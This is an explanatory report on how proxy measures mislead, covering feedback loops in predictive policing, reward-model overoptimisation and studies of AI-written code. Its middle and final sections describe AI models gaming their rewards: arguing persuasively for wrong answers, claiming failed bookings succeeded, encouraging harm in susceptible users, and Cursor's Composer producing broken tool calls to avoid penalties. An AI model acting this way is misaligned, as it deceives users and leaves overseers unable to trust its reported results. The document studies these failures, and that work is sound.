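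Ensign and colleagues explain this with an urn of red and black balls. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to district A if the ball was red or district B if it was black. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour to the urn. When both districts have the same crime rate, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. The officer might spend 90% of all days in district A only because of a few early finds.

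If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme, and every patrol ends up in the area with the higher rate. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the urn is half red. About 48% of new balls will be red (10 in every 21), so the red share tends to fall. The officer then visits A less often and finds fewer crimes there, which lowers the red share further. The same thing happens at any mixture of colours, because the expected share of red among new balls is below the share already in the urn.

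Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on the Oakland data, comparing the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share in the model moved towards 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported made the result less extreme but still wrong. This was a generous test because the researchers assumed that residents everywhere reported crimes at the true rate.

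The researchers' correction discards some of the crimes that police find. If officers go to district A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. If crime rates are equal, police find nine crimes in A for every one in B, and the software counts an average of 0.9 from each. In simulations, the corrected urn model approached the estimated crime rates. After the same change to its inputs, PredPol's forecasts were still noisy but also varied around the right ratio.

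Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if the crimes that police find or residents report don't track the true rate. It also requires knowing the chance that each district is patrolled. An office that assigns its own checkers can know the chance that each type of contract is checked. If it sends them to whichever type produced the most errors before, it could check supply contracts with an 11% error rate, ignore leases with a 10% error rate, and then use the unchecked leases as good examples for training. It would help to give each error more weight the less often the office checks that type of contract, provided it still checks some leases. With customer complaints, nobody knows the chance that a given error would have led to one.

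### A stable model can still be wrong

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that influence the data used to judge them. In its example, a bank that predicts a customer may default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A model is stable if retraining it on the data its use produces yields the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss (the penalty for prediction errors) once in use.

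One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the model forecasts a chance of heads of 0.5 + *θ*, and the actual chance is 0.7 + 0.2*θ*. If *θ* starts at 0.2, the actual chance is 0.74, so retraining moves *θ* to 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually to 0.25, where the forecast matches the actual chance. That model is stable and has an average squared error of 0.1875, but the error is slightly lower at *θ* = 0.333, about 0.1833. The forecast there is a little too high, but it raises the actual chance of heads, which makes the result easier to predict.

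Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model when the loss has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, every stable model is also close to an optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that outside those conditions, a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, and methods for finding stable models can converge on the worst. A developer can't easily tell when a stable model is far from the best because, as *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out, data from the model in use generally give no information about how another model would perform.

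The outcome in a rework record may also be false. Once none of system B's work is returned, the system is stable and, judged by recorded rework, optimal, because no model can have less than zero rework. Only a loss based on the right answers would show the errors it still makes.

### Estimating the errors nobody saw

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can give some idea of how many errors both missed. Suppose Ann and Ben separately review the same contracts. Ann finds 40 errors and Ben finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. Ben has found 12 of Ann's 40, or 30%. If he also found 30% of all the errors, there are 100 in total. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so about 42 remain that neither saw. In general, the estimated total is the two counts multiplied together and divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 12. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to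 estimate animal populations.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 133 if Ann and Ben had 9 errors in common instead of 12, and 80 if they had 15. They also have to work separately. If Ben sees Ann's notes, he will find more of her errors than he would have alone, and the larger overlap will make the estimate too low.

Shared blind spots have the same effect even when the reviewers never speak. The method uses the errors Ann found to measure how good Ben is at finding errors in general. If both notice wrong account numbers and overlook wrong deadlines, Ann's list consists mostly of errors that Ben finds easily, and he looks better than he is. Suppose there are 200 errors, 100 easy and 100 hard, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 90 errors, and on average they have 65 in common (64 easy and 1 hard). The formula gives a total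 of about 125. The two have found 115 different errors between them, so the estimate leaves about 10 still to be found, when there are actually 85.

Reviewers who specialise in different kinds of error make the estimate too high, because they find few of the same errors. But people with the same training or checklist, or two copies of one AI model, are more likely to miss the same errors, which makes the estimate too low. Errors that neither reviewer can find don't affect any of the three counts, so the estimate would be the same with ten such errors as with a thousand.

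## Experiments with models trained or scored on a stand-in for correctness

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without serving the true objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute it partly to using one score to represent many qualities, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same reward. Researchers can test this idea on tasks with known right answers.

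These experiments can establish cause, because the researchers train a model on the stand-in and compare it with the original on the same tasks. They don't show how often the same thing happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the tasks and sometimes deliberately built the weakness into the feedback. To check correctness, some experiments use a full set of tests, while others use only a better judge than the one that guided the training.

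### Pushing on a learned score

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, which is itself a proxy for quality.

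In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as answers are optimised more strongly against a reward model. Asking people to judge answers at every step would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

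The experiments used two methods. In best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to earn higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the pressure as *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical distance, between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. For best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score was close to *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *α* reflects the early benefit and *β* how quickly the harm grows. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), with different constants. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it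 correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues point out that normal, independent noise, as in the model of fifty contract-reading versions, can't make the gold score fall, so either the noise was of a different kind or another Goodhart effect lowered the score.

More preference data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in Goldilocks' Law, acted only as a form of early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

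Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs with these methods, and that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits well. The study used how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers as its stand-in for truth, so one AI system's preferences determined what counted as a decline.

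How much pressure a proxy can take depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also derived an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

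gain ≤ *σ*√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows, *σ* the spread of true quality among possible answers, and *p* the share of those answers that suit a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise the limit. More comparisons can, but going from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 40%. The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', much as Marklund and colleagues' theorem does.

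These results are fairly encouraging about proxies under moderate pressure. In one set of runs, Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the peak gold score still rose with more data. But they found each peak using the gold score, which a firm using a proxy doesn't have. They also reweighted or selected answers that a model had already written, without training it further, and used no human preferences. Random label errors also tend to average out as data accumulates, unlike errors that customers never notice.

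### Wrong answers that people accept

A gold model can show a proxy score diverging from a better score, but not whether people would be fooled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

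The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three rewards. For the question task, they used two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbots. For programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually run two or three simple tests. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other.

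They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from the original or the trained model.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
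|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only items that both models got wrong, so they compare detection on the same questions and problems. The detection rate, as defined for rework, fell from 59% to about 35% in the first row and from 70% to 52% in the last. After the model was trained with the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its answers, which is worse than random guessing.

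Training changed the model's outputs without making the evaluators careless. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The original model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, while the trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the slips that evaluators looked for. One of them passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

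As a control, Wen and colleagues trained a model on the true reward. Correctness did improve, and the model's remaining errors misled people far less often. So errors became harder to see because of training on a reward that had the evaluators' weaknesses in it, not because of training itself.

The size of the effect probably depends on the time limits, since an evaluator with an hour would catch more. The researchers also deliberately made the programming task easy to game by basing its reward on two tests. But a clerk checking contract entries may well have less than three minutes for each, and the preferences behind the general reward came from a public website that developers widely use to compare chatbots. The researchers also tried a detection technique based on a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately planted in another model's programs, but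 did little better than guessing on the model they had trained.

### Feedback from users who can't see the failure

People who use a system usually know less about its work than a paid evaluator does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model they started from had already had safety training and mostly behaved well.

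In one setting, the model had to book a flight or other ticket with a tool that failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and tended to react badly if the model mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of travelling, or asked for more information as if it had not yet tried to book. A false confirmation gets a good rating because the user won't find out until later, as with the wrong refund advice.

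In another setting, users talked to the model about personal problems. The researchers made only some users respond well to harmful encouragement, and gave each user a short background that hinted at their character. Even when the users who responded well were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while treating the others normally. At that share, someone reading 50 random conversations would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none of these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often showed no marked change.

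Williams and colleagues measured the harm by counting simulated users' actions and by having another language model judge the conversations. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to exploit a weakness in feedback, even a rare one. It can't show how many real users give such feedback, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' reactions.

### Feedback after the consequences

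If the problem is that users rate answers too early, asking them later might help. This is the main argument for judging systems by downstream outcomes, and *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it more directly than the other experiments here.

In the main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has the full details of three products, but the shopper has to ask for them. A shopper who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the feature gets −1. Otherwise the utility is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 gets about 0.67.

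A language model played the shoppers and supplied the feedback for training. In one version it judged the conversation immediately, and in the other it first saw from a simulation whether the purchase had met the shopper's need. The researchers also had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shoppers' satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
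| Simulated shoppers' utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People's immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People's utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People's regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The simulated shoppers and the people used chatbots built on different models, so the two parts of the table are not comparable. Within each part, though, the difference between the chatbots is large. The people at first rated both chatbots almost the same, with the worse one slightly ahead, so a manager who chose by that rating would have picked it. The ratings separated only after people learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to claim features that the products did not have.

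Besides the delay, it also helped that the simulation worked out the result of a purchase without using what the chatbot had said about the product, so exaggeration could not make the outcome look better. The simulation did not need to be very accurate. When the chatbot's own underlying model ran it instead of a model about ten times larger, simulated shoppers still had a positive utility of 0.12.

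Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for waiting longer. If consequences count for less the later they come, by a factor *γ* per step, then a window of *N* steps leaves out at most a share *γ*^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference in utility. With *γ* = 0.9, that limit is 31% after ten steps and about 4% after thirty. The argument depends on late consequences mattering less, so it would offer little reassurance to a firm whose largest loss comes when it misses a deadline in month eleven.

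This is the most favourable evidence for outcome measures among these experiments, but the conditions were close to ideal. The researchers told every buyer in the human study whether the product met the requirement, so no failed purchase could go unnoticed. The contract firm gets no such message about its deadlines. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so their feedback would have done less to correct a chatbot that wrongly said no product was suitable. The result supports using feedback from outcomes that reveal the error, but it doesn't show that later feedback is better in general.

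Feedback collected after users act can still reward bad advice if the harm comes later. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, which they call unrealistic, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acted and rated the rest of the conversation. Those who took the harmful step had a good experience at first, and the model learned to encourage it and leave out the drawbacks.

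### Missing answers

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on citations, legal jargon and length, not on whether the answer was right. During training, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward stayed near zero, on a scale that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

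The average true reward changed little, but the share of 320 test questions that the model answered correctly fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because it stopped giving answers in the required form. Before training, it answered 90% of the questions and got 55.6% of those right, for an average true reward of 0.90 × (0.556 − 0.444), or about 0.10. Afterwards, it answered 10.9% and got 65.7% of those right, for an average of 0.109 × (0.657 − 0.343), or about 0.03. The average fell only slightly because unanswered questions counted as zero.

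The apparent improvement among the remaining answers rests on only about 35 of them, and on a smaller test set the same figure fell. The cause of the missing answers is uncertain. The researchers had capped responses at 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and asked for the answer at the end. As the reward pushed the model to write more, its responses reached the cap, which may have cut off many answers. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from the model learning to avoid answering. They used one model and a single training run.

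The experiment is weak evidence about rework, because rework depends on correctness and this proxy never did. It is more useful as a warning about how to score missing work. A support system that ends conversations without a usable answer may also leave few recorded errors, and customers who give up will look the same in the record as those who got what they needed.

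## Studies of AI-written code after it is merged

Researchers chose the tasks in those experiments. Many open-source projects provide a record of ordinary work because their whole history is public. A project's repository stores its files and every past change, called a commit, with the date and author of each. Anyone who wants to change the code usually opens a pull request, a proposal that other people can read and comment on. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, can then close it, ask for changes, or merge it into the main version. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert it. Researchers can also measure the survival of each added line, the time until somebody edits or deletes it.

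Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run tests and open pull requests themselves. People judge their work by whether the tests pass, whether a maintainer merges the change, whether anyone later reverts it, and whether its lines remain in the codebase. These outcomes stand in for correctness, but code with an error can meet all four if no test covers the error, the maintainer overlooks it, and nobody who runs the code later traces a problem back to it.

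### From passing tests to merging

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, contains 500 real issues from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on each solution. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how many passing solutions a maintainer would accept. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written the code.

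The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Merging is therefore a noisy measure too. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

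Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had missed real errors. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer may reasonably refuse to merge code for those flaws, but they don't make it wrong, so the half that maintainers would refuse is not an error rate. The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 issues and found a valid solution to only one of those issues.

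METR does not say the result shows a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found signs that the gap was growing, but the trend was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release.

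The maintainers in METR's study knew they were taking part in a test of reviewing. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at what maintainers had actually merged. The researchers collected 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful, then ran 30 of the merged ones to see whether the improvement was real. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved the software by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover, though a change in behaviour isn't always a bug.

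In one pull request to the scheduling software Cal.com, an agent reported that it had made a function 85 times faster. One maintainer suggested a stricter test and another approved the change, but nobody reported repeating the speed measurement. The change was merged 1.1 hours after the agent proposed it.

Qi and colleagues picked only merged fixes that changed a test, so the 30 can't show how often merged fixes fail in general. Rejection seemed to be some evidence that a fix didn't work. Of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers managed to run, only six delivered the claimed improvement, although this check was rougher. But the chance of a merge also rose with the agent's track record in the repository, from between 31% and 37% to 70%, while fixes that came with tests were merged no more often than others. Agents may do better work in some projects. Maintainers may also check less once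 they have merged an agent's work a few times, in which case each merge makes the next one weaker evidence of correct work.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. The pull requests dated from December 2024 to July 2025 and came from public repositories with more than 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity).

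| Author | Revert rate within 90 days | Odds ratio against humans (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Humans | 11.5% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |

The agents differ from each other more than most of them differ from people, so an average for "AI-written code" would hide much of the variation. Kraishan found reverts by searching later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most for wording that indicated a revert. This method misses cases where someone rewrites the code without saying so, and it could also count a revert of some other change to the same file. The comparison with humans is also imprecise, because many of the agent pull requests must come from projects outside the human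 sample. The repositories that supplied that sample contained 9,750 agent pull requests, but the Codex figure alone is based on 17,756. People also give different agents different tasks.

A milder outcome is a later pull request that repairs the earlier one. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for these within 30 days of each merge in repositories with at least 500 stars. They first counted every later pull request labelled "fix" that changed at least one of the same files. By that standard, 22.9% of 4,505 agent merges had a follow-up fix. A language model then read each pair to judge whether the later change repaired the earlier one, and it confirmed a repair for only 4.5% of the merges. One of the researchers checked a sample of the model's positive verdicts and agreed with 90% of them.

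Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people over a period that covered both groups. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). They treat the rates as minimums because their search misses fixes that came more than 30 days after the merge, touched only other files, or were part of a larger change.

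This ratio is the product of the ratio of error rates and the ratio of detection rates. If errors in agent code and human code are equally likely to be detected, agents make about 1.6 times as many. If maintainers watch agents more closely and catch 1.6 times as large a share of their errors, the error rates are the same. If they catch only half as large a share, agents make more than three times as many errors.

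The number of recorded fixes also depends on who makes them. The agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent merges. If nobody had asked the agents to fix their own changes, and nobody else had made those fixes, the recorded fix rate would have been less than half as high, even though the code would have been worse.

The two studies also rank the agents differently, although both use pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of verified fixes in the other, at 5.5% against 3.7% for Devin. The studies cover different repositories and periods, and Codex's users may prefer repairing a change to undoing it. A buyer comparing Codex with Devin could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they measured reverts or fixes.

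### Which lines survive

Reverts and fixes concern whole pull requests, but *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. It compared agent and human code using a hazard ratio, which is the chance that an agent's line, if still unchanged on a given day, is changed that day, divided by the same chance for a human's line.

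For changes of every kind, the hazard ratio for agent lines relative to human lines was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), which is consistent with no difference or with a fairly large one in either direction. For corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, the ratio was 1.46 (1.02 to 2.08) in a model that treats different reasons for changing a line as competing risks, and 1.49 in a simpler model. Most of the difference came from bug fixes, which had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines after 180 days.

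A team that looked only at survival would have missed this. At the end of the study, 75.8% of agent lines were still unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human lines, partly because the agent lines were newer. People change code for many reasons, such as adding a feature or tidying the layout, and bug fixes are only a small part of the changes. Survival is therefore a poor measure of rework even when nobody is trying to raise it.

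Xia and Miller also asked why agent code fared worse in some projects than in others. For every ten percentage points more pull requests that a project merged without review, the hazard ratio for agent lines, which covers all changes and not just corrective ones, was about 6% higher. If the link is causal, it may be because reviewers catch some problems before merging that would otherwise come up later. But the link was barely statistically significant, and all six project characteristics in the analysis together explained 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also give their agents different work.

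Xia and Miller also ran automatic scanners on the code before and after every commit, so this part of their study did not depend on anybody noticing a problem. Agent code produced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line as human code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Kraishan, by contrast, searched new code in three programming languages for risky patterns and found at least one in a smaller share of agent pull requests (2.9%) than human ones (4.6%). Scanners can detect problems that users don't report, but the results depend on what the scanners check for, and neither study confirmed that the warnings were real weaknesses.

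### One dataset, 88 analyses

Studies of code survival disagree, and they differ in both data and methods. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, kept the data fixed and varied the methods. They used 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and ran 88 analyses with different but defensible choices. They compared human code with two groups of agent code, one from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which people supervise to varying degrees, and one from Devin, to which people hand over whole tasks.

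Devin's result depended on what the researchers counted.

| What counts once | Hazard ratio for Devin code (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 (0.43–1.89) |
| Each line, leaving out one very large pull request | 1.42 (0.87–2.34) |
| Each pull request | 1.19 (0.91–1.55) |
| Each block of consecutive added lines | 1.56 (1.07–2.28) |

The very large pull request contained 36,537 lines, almost 42% of all the Devin code in the dataset, and people had changed few of them. Devin code seems to last slightly longer than human code only if this pull request is included. Without it, people are estimated to be about 40% more likely to change a Devin line than a human-written one at any given moment. Only the figure for blocks is statistically significant.

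Results also depend on how researchers track lines of code. If someone adds a line at the top of a file, every line below it moves down by one, and a program that tracks lines by number will report changes to lines that no one edited. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that only 36% of the changes reported by this method were real. A method that follows each line as it moves was right 99% of the time.

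The researchers also varied how they calculated uncertainty. One commit that reformats a file can change hundreds of lines, so a thousand lines from one project contain much less information than the same number from different projects. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that people changed Devin code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines from the same repository changing together, only three did, no more than when they randomly shuffled the authorship labels. None of the 22 analyses within repositories found a difference, but only 31 repositories contained both kinds of code, so these analyses could only have detected a difference of about threefold or more.

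The results for the supervised agents were more consistent. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, more than would be expected by chance, and human code lasted longer in only one. Most of the evidence concerns Copilot.

These results support Xia and Miller's finding of no clear overall difference, which Rahman and colleagues reproduced when they applied the same design to their own data. The corrective result did not hold up as well, because it depended on which changes were classified as corrections. Many studies sort commits by keywords, and under those rules a commit whose message begins with "fix:" counts as a correction. In this dataset, one such commit was the first to change 128 lines of Devin code, but it only adjusted their style to suit an automatic check.

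Rahman and colleagues tested the methods against 618 commits that one of the researchers had sorted by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, keyword rules scored 0.38 and three language models scored about 0.7, close to the agreement between two people. After the researchers adjusted for the language models' mistakes, about 24% of the changes to both agent code and human code were corrections. The hand-sorted commits showed a higher share for the supervised agents (28% against 21%), but this gap did not appear in the much larger set that nobody had sorted by hand.

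This weakens the 46% figure but does not refute it. Xia and Miller used a language model to classify commits that their rules could not, and in a sample of 100 their method agreed almost perfectly with a person's labels. Their data also run to May 2026, while the code in the other dataset dates from July 2025 or earlier. But their confidence interval starts at 1.02, so even a modest number of wrong labels could make the result statistically insignificant.

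Rahman and colleagues also re-ran four other published designs, including those of Kraishan and of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and found that a single choice changed each result. Kraishan's odds ratios seem especially sensitive to such choices because the tests behind them ignore which pull requests come from the same project. The follow-up study compared code within repositories and had a model read each fix, so its higher fix rate for agents seems the better supported of the two findings.

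### Code that nobody has changed

Code can survive because it is correct, but also because nobody uses or reads it. If the contract firm's software miscalculates the deadline for contracts signed on 29 February, the faulty line will stay in place until such a contract arrives. Other code runs every day and produces slightly wrong results that nobody checks. Programmers may also leave a line alone because they don't understand the surrounding code and are afraid of breaking something. But they may keep editing a correct and popular feature because users ask for more. A company that rewards a model when its edits persist, as Cursor does, therefore rewards neglected code along with good code.

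Agents can produce code much faster than before, but people still read at the same speed, and Kraishan suggests that human attention is becoming the bottleneck. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding by Duma and colleagues (2026) that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. Copilot's pull requests with review records already drew an average of 3.6 human reviews each.

This affects how to read a flat revert rate. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and reverts three. After adopting a coding agent, it merges 200 and reverts six, while maintainers accept the same share of proposals as before. A manager who looks at merges and reverts would conclude that the team does twice as much work of the same quality.

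| | Before the agent | After, same detection | After, lower detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Error rate | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong changes | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Reverts | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong changes left in the code | 2 | 4 | 9 |

In the middle column, the manager's conclusion is right, although the number of errors left in the code doubles. In the last column, the same people have half as much time for each change and catch a smaller share of the errors. The revert rate is still 3%, but the error rate has risen by half. The steady acceptance rate doesn't show that the manager is right, because hurried maintainers may approve work they would once have sent back.

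A flat revert rate makes a large increase in obvious failures, such as crashes at start-up, unlikely. Like the contract firm's deadlines, it is much weaker evidence about errors that take effort to find. Xia and Miller cite a study by He and colleagues of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but there were lasting increases in code complexity and scanner warnings, which slowed the projects down in the long run.

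## Reports from companies and users of AI products

The company behind Cursor, the code editor that those 807 projects adopted, also trains its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer on users' reactions. The company serves the model, records what users do, turns their reactions into a reward, retrains the model and releases the new version, in a cycle that takes about five hours.

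### Cursor's five-hour loop

AI companies mostly train coding models in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but its user is not, so Cursor uses real people. Each training cycle begins with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. The company's software converts users' reactions into rewards, and the training procedure adjusts the model to increase those rewards. Staff then test the new version and release it if they find no serious decline.

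The speed matters because training works best on data from the version of the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues measured that decline with their gold model.

Cursor compared versions of its Composer model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The newer version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor's post doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or any margin of error.

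Complaints may have dropped because the model made fewer errors, because users caught fewer of them, or because users waited less. The rise in surviving edits makes a real improvement more plausible, but both figures come from the same users, and neither would reflect errors those users had not yet noticed.

### Cases that dropped out of the count

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. The model then learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a bad reward.

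Training can produce broken calls without the model planning them. On a hard task, most real attempts end badly, so training makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 100%, broken calls, the only action that training never penalises, become more likely. On easy tasks, successful attempts are rewarded and become more likely, which makes broken calls less likely.

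Here is an invented example with 800 easy tasks, of which the model completes 95%, and 200 hard ones, of which it completes 40%.

| | Real attempts at every task | Broken calls on hard tasks, discarded | Broken calls on hard tasks, counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 840 | 760 | 760 |
| Tasks counted | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Recorded success rate | 84% | 95% | 76% |

In the middle column, the model does less work and gets a much better score. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as negative examples, so that they lower the score, as in the last column.

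In the other failure, Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user to clarify the request instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions never became a disadvantage. Without a change, the share of responses containing an edit would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the trend and changed the reward to stabilise it.

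Both behaviours improved the record by changing which cases counted, much as police officers did when they left unsolved crimes out of the books.

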